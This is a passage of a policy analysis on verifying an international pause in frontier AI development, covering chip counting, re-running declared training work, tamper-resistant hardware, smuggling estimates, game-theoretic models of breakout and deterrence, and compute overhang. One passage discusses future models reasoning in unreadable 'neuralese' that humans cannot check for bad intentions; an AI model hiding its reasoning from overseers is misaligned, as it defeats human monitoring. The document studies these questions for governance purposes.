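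Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. But the limit wouldn't prevent training within a single group. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would need about 310 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but seven and a half months for one of 10²⁴. Link limits could therefore help enforce a threshold near the frontier, but not the lower one in the MIRI draft.

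Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem, because a group of chips generating practice attempts for a new model may look much like one answering customers.

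### Re-running declared work

Inspectors could also ask the developer to declare what its chips did, then check a sample of that declaration. During training, the developer would save snapshots of the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random and repeat the work on chips they trusted, starting from the earlier snapshot. If the result was close to the later snapshot, the declaration for that interval would probably be true.

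Suppose a developer divides a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 5 per cent of them. If inspectors re-ran 60 intervals chosen at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. Re-running them would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nine days on 10,000 H100s. Shorter intervals would reduce the computation needed for each check, but the developer would have to store more snapshots. At two terabytes each, 10,000 snapshots of a trillion-parameter model already occupy 20,000 terabytes.

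Inspectors would have to accept some mismatch, since small differences in arithmetic accumulate. A developer might exploit this tolerance to claim work it never did, and Baker and colleagues say that tests to catch such fakes still need research. Inspectors also need chips they trust. If they distrust the developer's type of chip, simulating it on other hardware could cost about 10,000 times as much, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. Checking inference this way would mean storing customers' questions and the model's answers, many of them private.

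A true declaration can still be incomplete, so inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would be enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about 1 per cent of the largest run of known size, but five times the MIRI draft's limit. Sensors that record power use or temperature could help inspectors estimate how heavily the chips had been used.

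The comparison depends on knowing how long the declared work should have taken. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining. An inspector who did not know which end of that range applied to a run could not tell whether it needed all the declared chip-hours or fewer than half of them. Baker and colleagues list improving utilisation estimates among the problems researchers still have to solve.

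### Tamper-resistant hardware

A chip could keep its own record of what it did. Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which stops them from running unapproved basic software. The approved software could make the chip sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data went into it. This would be far more precise than inferring the work from electricity use. But the certificates would be only as reliable as the chip's defences, which the owner could attack in private for years.

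Chip security features have a mixed track record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing features. Apple's secure boot has become much harder to break since the early 2010s, so improvement is possible. However, a hardware flaw usually can't be removed without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock of chips is now many times larger.

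Separate devices beside the chips avoid some of these difficulties. Network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check it for anything that did not match the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that complete coverage would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips, and that owners would have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic. Another design puts a secure processor beside the chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Some versions could also block forbidden work, which would give whoever controlled them considerable power over another country's data centres.

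Nearly every AI chip might need its own device to keep the margin of error small, so factories would have to make millions of these devices. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

### Prototypes and plans in late 2026

Technology for checking how other people use their chips is much less developed than methods for counting them. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from one another. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group, to run safety tests on AI models confidentially. Developers have also released a limited version of signed work certificates as open-source software. These projects show that the software can work among willing partners, but not that it could withstand a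 government with physical control of the chips.

Most of the rest is still at the design stage. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the great majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. They thought engineers could design and test one form of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the plan's monitoring technology was still one to two years away. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same equipment, but the technology does not seem to have become much closer to ready between them.

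Lack of money may explain part of the delay. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for the secure processor in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Governments could spend far more, but devices that must withstand another state's engineers also need years of testing by people trying to break them.

If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could accept more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can enter the building, read the code and question the staff does not need the chips' verification technology to be perfect. It is unclear whether the United States or China would ever allow such access to its leading laboratories.

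### How many chips would stay uncounted

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but nobody has tested this. It also estimates that a covert Chinese project could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's stock of computing power (an 80 per cent interval) if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its part competently. The 1.5 per cent of chips that governments would not find is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

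The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100e. This would be 0.75 per cent of the 200 million assumed in the scenario for the start of 2029, or 0.5 per cent if the stock had reached 300 million when the deal began. A co-author says the figure does not account for catching the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e.

MIRI says nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring under its proposal, but guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, repeating the largest training run of known size would take four years with 10,000 and 29 days with 500,000, so the unmonitored chips could be anything from a minor nuisance to a serious danger. MIRI expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

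Smuggling provides some real-world evidence on whether chips can be counted. Epoch AI added up allegations in US indictments and press investigations and reached nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. After allowing for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, it arrived at a median estimate of 530,000 H100e. A second method, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

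| Estimate | What it measures | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk analyst | Total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Plan A's authors | Chips available to a covert Chinese project when a deal begins | 1.5 million H100e | 0.1–1.4% of world stock |
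| MIRI | Chips left unmonitored under its draft treaty | None given | 10,000–500,000 H100e |

The three smuggling estimates are less independent than they look. The analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from the 2024 figure in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Epoch AI's count of sellers also closely follows that paper's model. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

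Smugglers have already moved about twice the share of the world's chips that governments are expected to miss under Plan A. This doesn't refute the plan, because smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, and China would have to declare them with its other chips if it joined an agreement. But the smuggling shows how little the United States can learn from its own companies' records once a chip has left the country. Without China's cooperation, inspectors would have to look for chips whose last known owner may be a front company in a third country.

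Outsiders could also estimate a country's chips from the services that use them, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts for China. It assigns 45,000 H100e to a group of uses that includes government surveillance, industrial systems and military-related work, but calls this its least reliable figure because military AI leaves almost no public trace. A related ChinaTalk article calls for the US government to make cloud providers identify their customers because estimates of China's total vary so much.

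### A fixed error on a growing stock

If governments always miss the same percentage of chips, the number they miss grows with the stock. At the end of 2025, 1.5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e was 300,000. Gathered in one place at 40 per cent utilisation, that many could complete the largest training run of known size in 48 days. A year later, 1.5 per cent of a stock of about 50 million was 750,000, which could complete the same run in 19 days. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 1.5 per cent will be nearly 2 million by the end of 2027, and the run could take 7 days.

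Better algorithms make errors in the count matter more. If the FLOP needed for a given level of performance halve every eight months, each hidden chip can do work that would have taken 2.8 chips a year earlier. Because the stock of chips is also growing, the danger from a fixed percentage error, measured against a fixed level of capability, grows about sevenfold each year.

Chips missed when an agreement begins are a one-off loss. The number would be larger the longer governments waited to sign, but it should not grow afterwards if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory. An error in measuring use, however, continues for as long as the agreement does. If inspectors can account for only 95 per cent of the work on declared chips, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 2.5 million H100e today and would be 6.5 million a year later. Baker and colleagues therefore expect monitoring with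 external devices to be most useful early in an agreement, when leaving a relatively small fraction of computing unexplained matters less.

### Military and trade secrets

Inspection could expose what companies and governments most want to protect. A developer's weights and training code are worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who can read them can also steal them. A monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" argument rests largely on this problem.

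Counting chips exposes relatively little sensitive information. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a data centre's location is probably no more sensitive. For checks on use, they propose a small cluster that both countries guard. The inspecting country would supply and protect the chips, while the developer would control everything that left the cluster. Weights and data could go in, but the only output might be a "pass" or "fail". Both countries could use identical monitoring devices with simple, published designs, keep all the devices off the internet and take random samples apart.

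These precautions would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but they would make an unclear result harder to resolve. An inspector who saw only "fail" would want to know why, and each answer would reveal more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate inside the sealed cluster and have their memories erased afterwards, but say it is unclear when such systems will be capable and reliable enough. Chip designers might also have to disclose much about their hardware to a foreign government before it would trust the results.

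Military data centres would probably be the hardest to open to inspectors. Exempting them would protect their secrets but would also give a government somewhere to train a prohibited model. Negotiators could limit the number of chips in exempt sites and let inspectors count them without seeing what they are running. The limit would have to be low, since 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest known training run in under five months.

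Verification could also benefit companies. Baker and colleagues argue that if the US government could check how foreign customers used their chips, it could drop some blanket export bans and let American companies sell more.

### Surveillance of computing

Many critics of Plan A said that tracking chips would create an Orwellian surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules would require factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. It compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, where manufacturers and pharmacies keep records and the drug is still cheap. An expert it consulted thought the rules would move the chip industry from about the 20th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. Astral Codex Ten's own guess was a rise from the 40th to the 75th. Both estimates are impressions, but even the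 larger increase would fall mainly on a few very big companies.

Ordinary computers would stay outside the rules at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and no government could organise that in secret. At present growth rates, Astral Codex Ten expects production of consumer devices to approach twice its current level in the mid-2030s. If that happened, governments might tax the devices or require chips that cannot train AI.

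The comparison with medicines works better for counting chips than for checking what they do. A pharmacy's records show who bought a drug, but a data centre's records contain people's private conversations, which concerned 1a3orn. Astral Codex Ten answers that Plan A asks consumer services to keep no records, and that companies already monitor these conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to report the attacker's messages to the police. This shows that users have less privacy than they may think, but that is a weak argument for also giving two governments access, particularly since the plan would allow so few chips for services that keep no records.

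Astral Codex Ten also points to rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 when it allowed sales of certain chips to China. The rules require chip makers to identify their customers and certify the customers' physical security, and they require an outside laboratory to confirm the chips' speed. Few people called these rules dystopian, but they give the US government information about foreign buyers, while Plan A would also give China information about American buyers.

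The objection is stronger against the MIRI draft, because a limit of 16 H100s would affect universities and small companies that a limit of thousands of chips would not. Baker and colleagues chose their higher threshold partly to avoid that intrusion. They see verification as a way for governments to watch the frontier and prepare defences before the same abilities spread to people who aren't inspected. They don't expect it to keep dangerous systems out of smaller groups' hands indefinitely.

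## How long would a pause hold while chips accumulate?

Even if inspectors could count every chip and confirm that nobody was training a stronger model, a pause could become less stable every month because factories would keep delivering chips. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how quickly this would happen in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The paper models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while their data centres keep growing. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years it would need 5.74. The gap between the two countries' AI models would stay the same while both complied, so testing those models would not reveal that the follower could catch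 up faster.

### Why the follower gets faster

The follower advances by copying the leader and by doing its own research. In Gan's main example, copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so closing its six-month lag takes twice that long.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and moves 1 unit a month, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 through its own research. Copying then closes 0.8 ÷ 6, or 13.3 per cent, of the remaining gap each month. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has covered about 4.1 units, but the last 1.9 take it another six months. The general formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm, is:

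months to catch up = ln(1 + copying speed ÷ own research speed) ÷ share of the gap copied each month

With these numbers it gives ln(1 + 0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.133, or 12.1 months.

More chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After one year of the pause, the follower's own research would cover 0.4 units a month, and the formula gives 8.2 months. After two years, it would cover 0.8 units a month, and the formula gives 5.2 months. Gan's own figures are slightly higher and come from a fuller calculation in which chips keep arriving during the breakout and better models speed up research.

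The formula's result shrinks only because the two countries add chips. If neither added any, it would stay at 12 months throughout the pause.

### The price of deterrence

In Gan's model, the response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The main example sets the restart time at zero. Inspectors do not have to find every breakout within the response window, as long as the risk of discovery makes cheating not worthwhile.

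Gan gives each country four possible payoffs, in arbitrary units. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the deal, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. A country that discovers a breakout will restart, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the country that broke out then also gets 1.0.

Suppose monitoring would turn up a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, at random times. The chance that a breakout stays hidden throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if:

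3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so mw must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), which is 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation. The minimum monitoring needed, m, is 0.383 ÷ w, which rises as the window, w, shrinks.

Both countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan assumes that it costs each of them 27 × m. A country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the deal compared with a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The deal is therefore worth having only if:

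0.383 ÷ w ≤ 0.0556, which means w ≥ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. At month 18, each country's payoff after funding enough monitoring is 1.04, just above the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24, that payoff would be 0.70, so both countries would refuse to fund the monitoring.

This kind of deterrence may be weaker than governments would want. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout would have only about a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. That is enough in the model because each government compares only average payoffs. With Gan's baseline costs, the two governments could afford this level of monitoring. An even chance of catching a breakout in time would require ln 2 ÷ 12, or 0.058 findings a month, which would cost slightly more than either country gains from the deal. A 90 per cent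 chance would cost more than three times the gain.

### How far the date moves

The 18.9-month date depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows Gan's results for a planned 36-month pause. Each case makes one change to the main example, except where the countries are equal.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the deal pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
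| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's own chance to cheat also improves as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
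| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the deal is worth keeping until the pause has less time left than a breakout would need to succeed.

Verified safety research extends the deal by making it more attractive to keep. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the research cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. As an illustration, Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent chance assumed under the deal, lowering it to 6.8 per cent and raising the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout would then be less tempting, and both countries would pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. The benefit would remain even if checking the research made monitoring up to 27 per cent more expensive.

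A pause would hold for less time between more evenly matched rivals. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries' models were equally good, a country that cheated would be ahead at once. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive, and depending on that assumption, the deal is either never worthwhile or worthwhile for up to 22.8 months. Plan A would move the United States and China towards this harder case by publishing the leaders' algorithms and raising China's share of the world's chips.

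### What the date rests on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. The payoffs assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Gan also tried the risks implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, which are 2.3 per cent with a 36-month pause and 80 per cent in a race. The deal was then worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather leave a breakout unanswered than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible. With a 28 per cent risk in a race, the deal stopped being worthwhile almost immediately, because the countries had too little to gain from it. The main example therefore lies in a fairly favourable range between these two cases.

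In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out of a 36-month pause at its start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after the pause ends. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it before the leader moved ahead again.

Gan's growth rate is probably too high for most pauses. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and the world's total stock was growing 2.6-fold a year in late 2026. The growth rate in the country most likely to cheat matters most. Chinese companies' computing power grew nearly fivefold over 2024 and 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year.

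The simplified formula roughly shows the difference this makes. With fourfold growth, its catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after 17 months, slightly earlier than in Gan's full model.

| Yearly growth of the follower's computing power | Basis for the rate | The deal stops paying after |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Gan's assumption | 17 months |
| 2.6-fold | World chip stock in late 2026 | 25 months |
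| 2.3-fold | Nvidia's chips since 2019 | 28 months |
| 1.6-fold | Middle of Plan A's range for 2034 to 2040 | 50 months |
| None | A freeze on chips | No limit |

Plan A's full pause on capabilities would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Its planned chip growth in those years is about 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year, far slower than Gan assumes. At the middle rate, the deal would stop being worthwhile about ten months before the pause was due to end. At the top of the range, the deal would stop being worthwhile in less than three years. These figures are based on the follower needing 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but China would probably need less by 2035.

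The MIRI draft would be more exposed to chip accumulation, because it could last for decades and does not cap the total number of chips. After five years of fourfold growth, the follower could catch up in about a month. Monitored chip factories could keep producing under the draft, so its restrictions on factories might slow that growth only if inspectors could not get access to some of the factories.

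### The older overhang debate

Accumulated chips also affect what happens when a pause ends. "Compute overhang" is a long-standing term for computing power that builds up while something limits its use for stronger models, and that developers could quickly redirect to them. In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that building advanced AI sooner would leave less of an overhang and make progress more gradual. An open letter that March called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Opponents replied that developers would resume with more chips and make a larger jump in capability. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also by Gan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom still lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

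Gan models how much a pause could shorten a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes a takeoff would take 18 months at full speed. After a 36-month pause, the leader would have 64 times as much computing power and could complete it in 3.6 months.

Whether faster progress after a pause is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attributes part of the risk to each month in which a powerful model is in use and part to each step to a stronger one. A laboratory that resumes with more chips spends fewer months at each level of capability. A pause in the first 12.8 months of the takeoff would therefore lower the total risk even if nobody learned anything about safety during it, while a later one would raise it. This result assumes that the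 danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, perhaps because testers can't keep up, the accumulated chips could make even an early pause harmful.

Most supporters of a pause expect people to use the time for safety research, and in Gan's scenario that research matters more than the overhang. A year of research at the normal rate would cut later risk by nearly two-thirds. With the extra research that both countries would do during a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80 per cent to 7 per cent, despite the growth in chips. But those figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other's AI. If the other country's takeoff continues and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause would be 79 per cent.

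### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, applies the overhang worry to Plan A. He fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Plan A would hold this back by restricting software while the two countries built up hardware. Davidson compares the new chips to "dry tinder" piling up around a fire that has been stopped only temporarily.

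His calculation starts from the plan's figures for the growth of the world's computing power, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so it makes the explosion about 25 times as fast (5²). A 10,000-fold increase is four steps, so it makes the explosion about 600 times as fast (5⁴). If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

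Algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each would have to worry that another would go first. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable, because a government that expected a rival to break out would be tempted to break out sooner.

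The arithmetic is correct, but the speeds depend on the factor of five holding over four tenfold steps, which is far outside anybody's experience. Gan assumes a smaller gain, with four times the computing power doubling the speed of research, so ten times the power makes it only about 3.2 times as fast. A reader of Davidson's essay also objected that some research takes a fixed amount of time, because people need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take under each assumption. In the last column, 5 per cent of the year's work cannot go any faster, a figure chosen only for illustration.

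| Growth in computing power | Five times as fast per tenfold step | 3.2 times as fast per tenfold step | Five times as fast, except for 5% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (2033) | 15 days | 37 days | 32 days |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 14 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

If even a small part of the research cannot speed up, the growth after 2033 matters much less than Davidson's figures imply. But even the longest time in the table, about five weeks, would leave two governments very little time to assess the evidence and decide what to do.

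How much the overhang matters also depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson accepts that if a race were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could not make things much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, Plan A's chips could create a new danger. The overhang should therefore most worry people who expect AI to go fairly well without a deal.

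### Limiting hardware or limiting software

Davidson would instead have governments first ban new chip factories and additions to the stock of computing power, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Since most improvements would go into use as they arrived, less unused capability would build up. In Gan's model, a freeze on chips would also stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking.

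Davidson's best argument is that a freeze is easier to reverse. If governments started with a freeze and later found they needed more computing power for safety, they could build it, although this would take time. If they started by building and then found they could not control the chips, they would have to destroy expensive data centres and factories. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer overall, but this makes him lean towards starting with software.

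Plan A favours progress from hardware over progress from algorithms, partly because governments can guard chips, whereas algorithms leak. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, a covert project can benefit from nearly all of it. If it comes from larger numbers of monitored chips, the covert project falls behind. Suppose the project has 1.5 million H100e when the world has 300 million, a share of 0.5 per cent. If the world's stock then grew 100-fold and the project's did not grow, its share would fall to 0.005 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Under a freeze, the covert project would keep its 0.5 per cent until its chips wore out, and would benefit from every algorithm that leaked.

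The other reason given is that spare computing power can make up for the inefficiency of safer methods. Today's reasoning models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Future models might reason more efficiently in internal codes that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". Governments could ban neuralese and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. If readable reasoning took ten times as much computing power, a 100-fold increase in chips would offset that and still leave the equivalent of a tenfold increase. Davidson agrees that this is an important advantage. He replies that people will eventually have to learn to control models with unreadable reasoning anyway, and could do so with help from weaker models whose reasoning they can read.

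The case for building up hardware depends on governments being able to disable the chips if the deal collapses. The plan relies on mutual destruction of compute, in which each country could destroy the other's data centres. One author says that without such preparations, a large build-up could easily leave the world in more danger than if it had never slowed down. He favours a build-up only as part of a deal that includes these preparations.

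It also depends on inspection becoming more accurate as the stock grows. To rule out the misuse of 1 million H100e, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of a stock of 300 million, and about 99.997 per cent of a stock of 30 billion. If they could not, the covert project's share would not shrink as the authors expect.

Davidson's alternative depends on governments being able to control software, which may be harder. If the FLOP needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, ten years of progress would be equivalent to having about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as much computing power. That is more than the 10,000-fold increase in chips under Plan A. The rate may well not last that long, especially if developers have no new chips for experiments. But a freeze on hardware alone would not stop the danger from growing, so regulators would have to slow software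 progress as well.

A commenter in the wider debate over pauses compared a pause to the years before Pearl Harbor, when navies built few ships but engineers kept improving aircraft. When war came, aircraft carriers dominated the fighting at sea. The comparison is loose, but it illustrates how progress can continue in areas a limit does not cover.

To keep software from spreading, Davidson suggests that companies could improve their security and favour algorithms that work only with very large numbers of chips. They could also design software and authorised chips together, so that the best methods would run badly on any chips a covert project was likely to own. Nobody has tried these measures as part of a treaty. Slowing copying has a large effect in Gan's model. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth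 of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. However, the benefit of slower growth would build up later in a long pause.

Plan A would have to slow software progress too, although it would publish new algorithms. One reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two by steering research away from unsafe directions. The reader also thought that companies and countries willing to bend the rules would benefit.

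Davidson's argument about reversibility seems strong for the first years of a deal, when nobody would know whether inspection worked. Plan A's argument about covert projects becomes stronger the longer a deal lasts, because a hidden fleet would have a growing chance of catching up with a frozen world. Governments could also build up much less than Plan A proposes. A tenfold increase would be enough to run a method that needed ten times the computing power. By the AI Futures Project's factor of five, it would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to about ten weeks, rather than to a day as under Plan A's buildup.

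### How likely a deal is to fail

One of Plan A's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be 6.7 per cent a year, or 29 per cent over a five-year pause. The risk would probably not be constant, because governments change and, in Gan's model, the temptation to cheat grows relative to what monitoring can deter. A participant in the online debate who had run several war games of such agreements reported that the agreements often broke down.

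A co-author estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that, under Plan A, a covert project overtakes the open ones or comes close enough to force them to respond. He thinks a covert project would have slightly worse consequences than a breakdown, but that a breakdown is the greater danger because it is more likely, and that it gets too little attention. This is a problem for the plan because the growth in chips that weakens covert projects also makes a breakdown more dangerous.

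If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. They probably aren't, because the discovery of a covert project could end the deal, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. Even so, the plan's own supporters appear to think it is about as likely as not to fail in one of these ways.

The co-author still thinks the attempt is worthwhile. He gives a 95 per cent chance of a great future if a ten-year slowdown follows the path in the scenario, 50 per cent if the slowdown is enforced only by strict limits on computing power, with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 per cent if there is no slowdown. Given the 40 per cent chance of success, Plan A would lead to a great future 38 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.95) even if every failure ended in disaster. On these numbers, it would be better than no deal.

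Someone more optimistic about AI would reach the opposite conclusion. If the chance of a great future without a deal were 90 per cent, Plan A would be worthwhile only if a failed deal still left a chance of at least 87 per cent ((0.9 − 0.38) ÷ 0.6). Davidson's overhang would make that very hard. All of these probabilities are personal judgements, and people disagree about the plan largely because they disagree about the chance of a great future without it.

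*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 review of responses to the plan, also gives the risk of collapse as the main reason for rejecting a complete shutdown of AI development. It is sympathetic to a shutdown but says one would probably be unstable over time and hard to win support for. This is a good argument against a shutdown that leaves all the chips in place, because each year would add to the jump when the shutdown ended. It is much weaker against one that also stops chip production, since the stock would shrink as old chips wore out.

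### Setting an end date

A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys existing international agreements and recommends starting with a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions under which AI development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

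The fixed period would give the organisation time to learn what the conditions should be, but chip growth limits how long the period can safely last. In Gan's main example, the deal would stop being worthwhile five months before a two-year period ended. Detection rules would also have to change during the period. A requirement to find any breakout within ten months would be good enough at the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when it needs 8.61 months. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier restart. However, a restart date known in advance would encourage both countries to stockpile chips for it, unless the agreement also limited deliveries.

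## What could be done in time against a breakout?

In Gan's model, the threat of a response deters cheating only if the response can arrive before the cheater catches up. Other governments would have to detect that something was wrong, attribute it to a particular country or company, decide what to do and do it. There seem to be no published estimates of how long the whole sequence would take, but existing rules, proposals and past cases suggest how widely the time for each step could vary.

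| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hours, if chips report their work almost continuously | 90 days, if inspectors rely on the chip lists in the MIRI draft |
| Attribute | Immediate, if a registered chip signs the report | No end in sight: nobody has proved where Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went |
| Decide | One day: Israel bombed Iran the day after the IAEA's board found it in breach | 15 months: the same board then took until September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council |
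| Act | One hour: OpenAI's target for halting one of its own runs | Two months: Gan's slower case for restarting a paused programme |

The fast cases make a quick response look easier than it is. Israel had almost certainly prepared its attack long before the board voted, and OpenAI can halt a run in an hour because it owns the chips.

The next table shows the time left for detection, called the response window, for several of the breakout times calculated earlier and for responses that take from an hour to 40 days.

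| Breakout | Response takes 40 days | 7 days | 1 day | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run of known size on 100,000 H100s (145 days) | 105 days | 138 days | 144 days | 145 days |
| The same run on 500,000 H100s (29 days) | None | 22 days | 28 days | 29 days |
| Intelligence explosion in 2040, if 5% of the work cannot speed up (19 days) | None | 12 days | 18 days | 19 days |
| The same explosion, if all the work speeds up (14 hours) | None | None | None | 13 hours |

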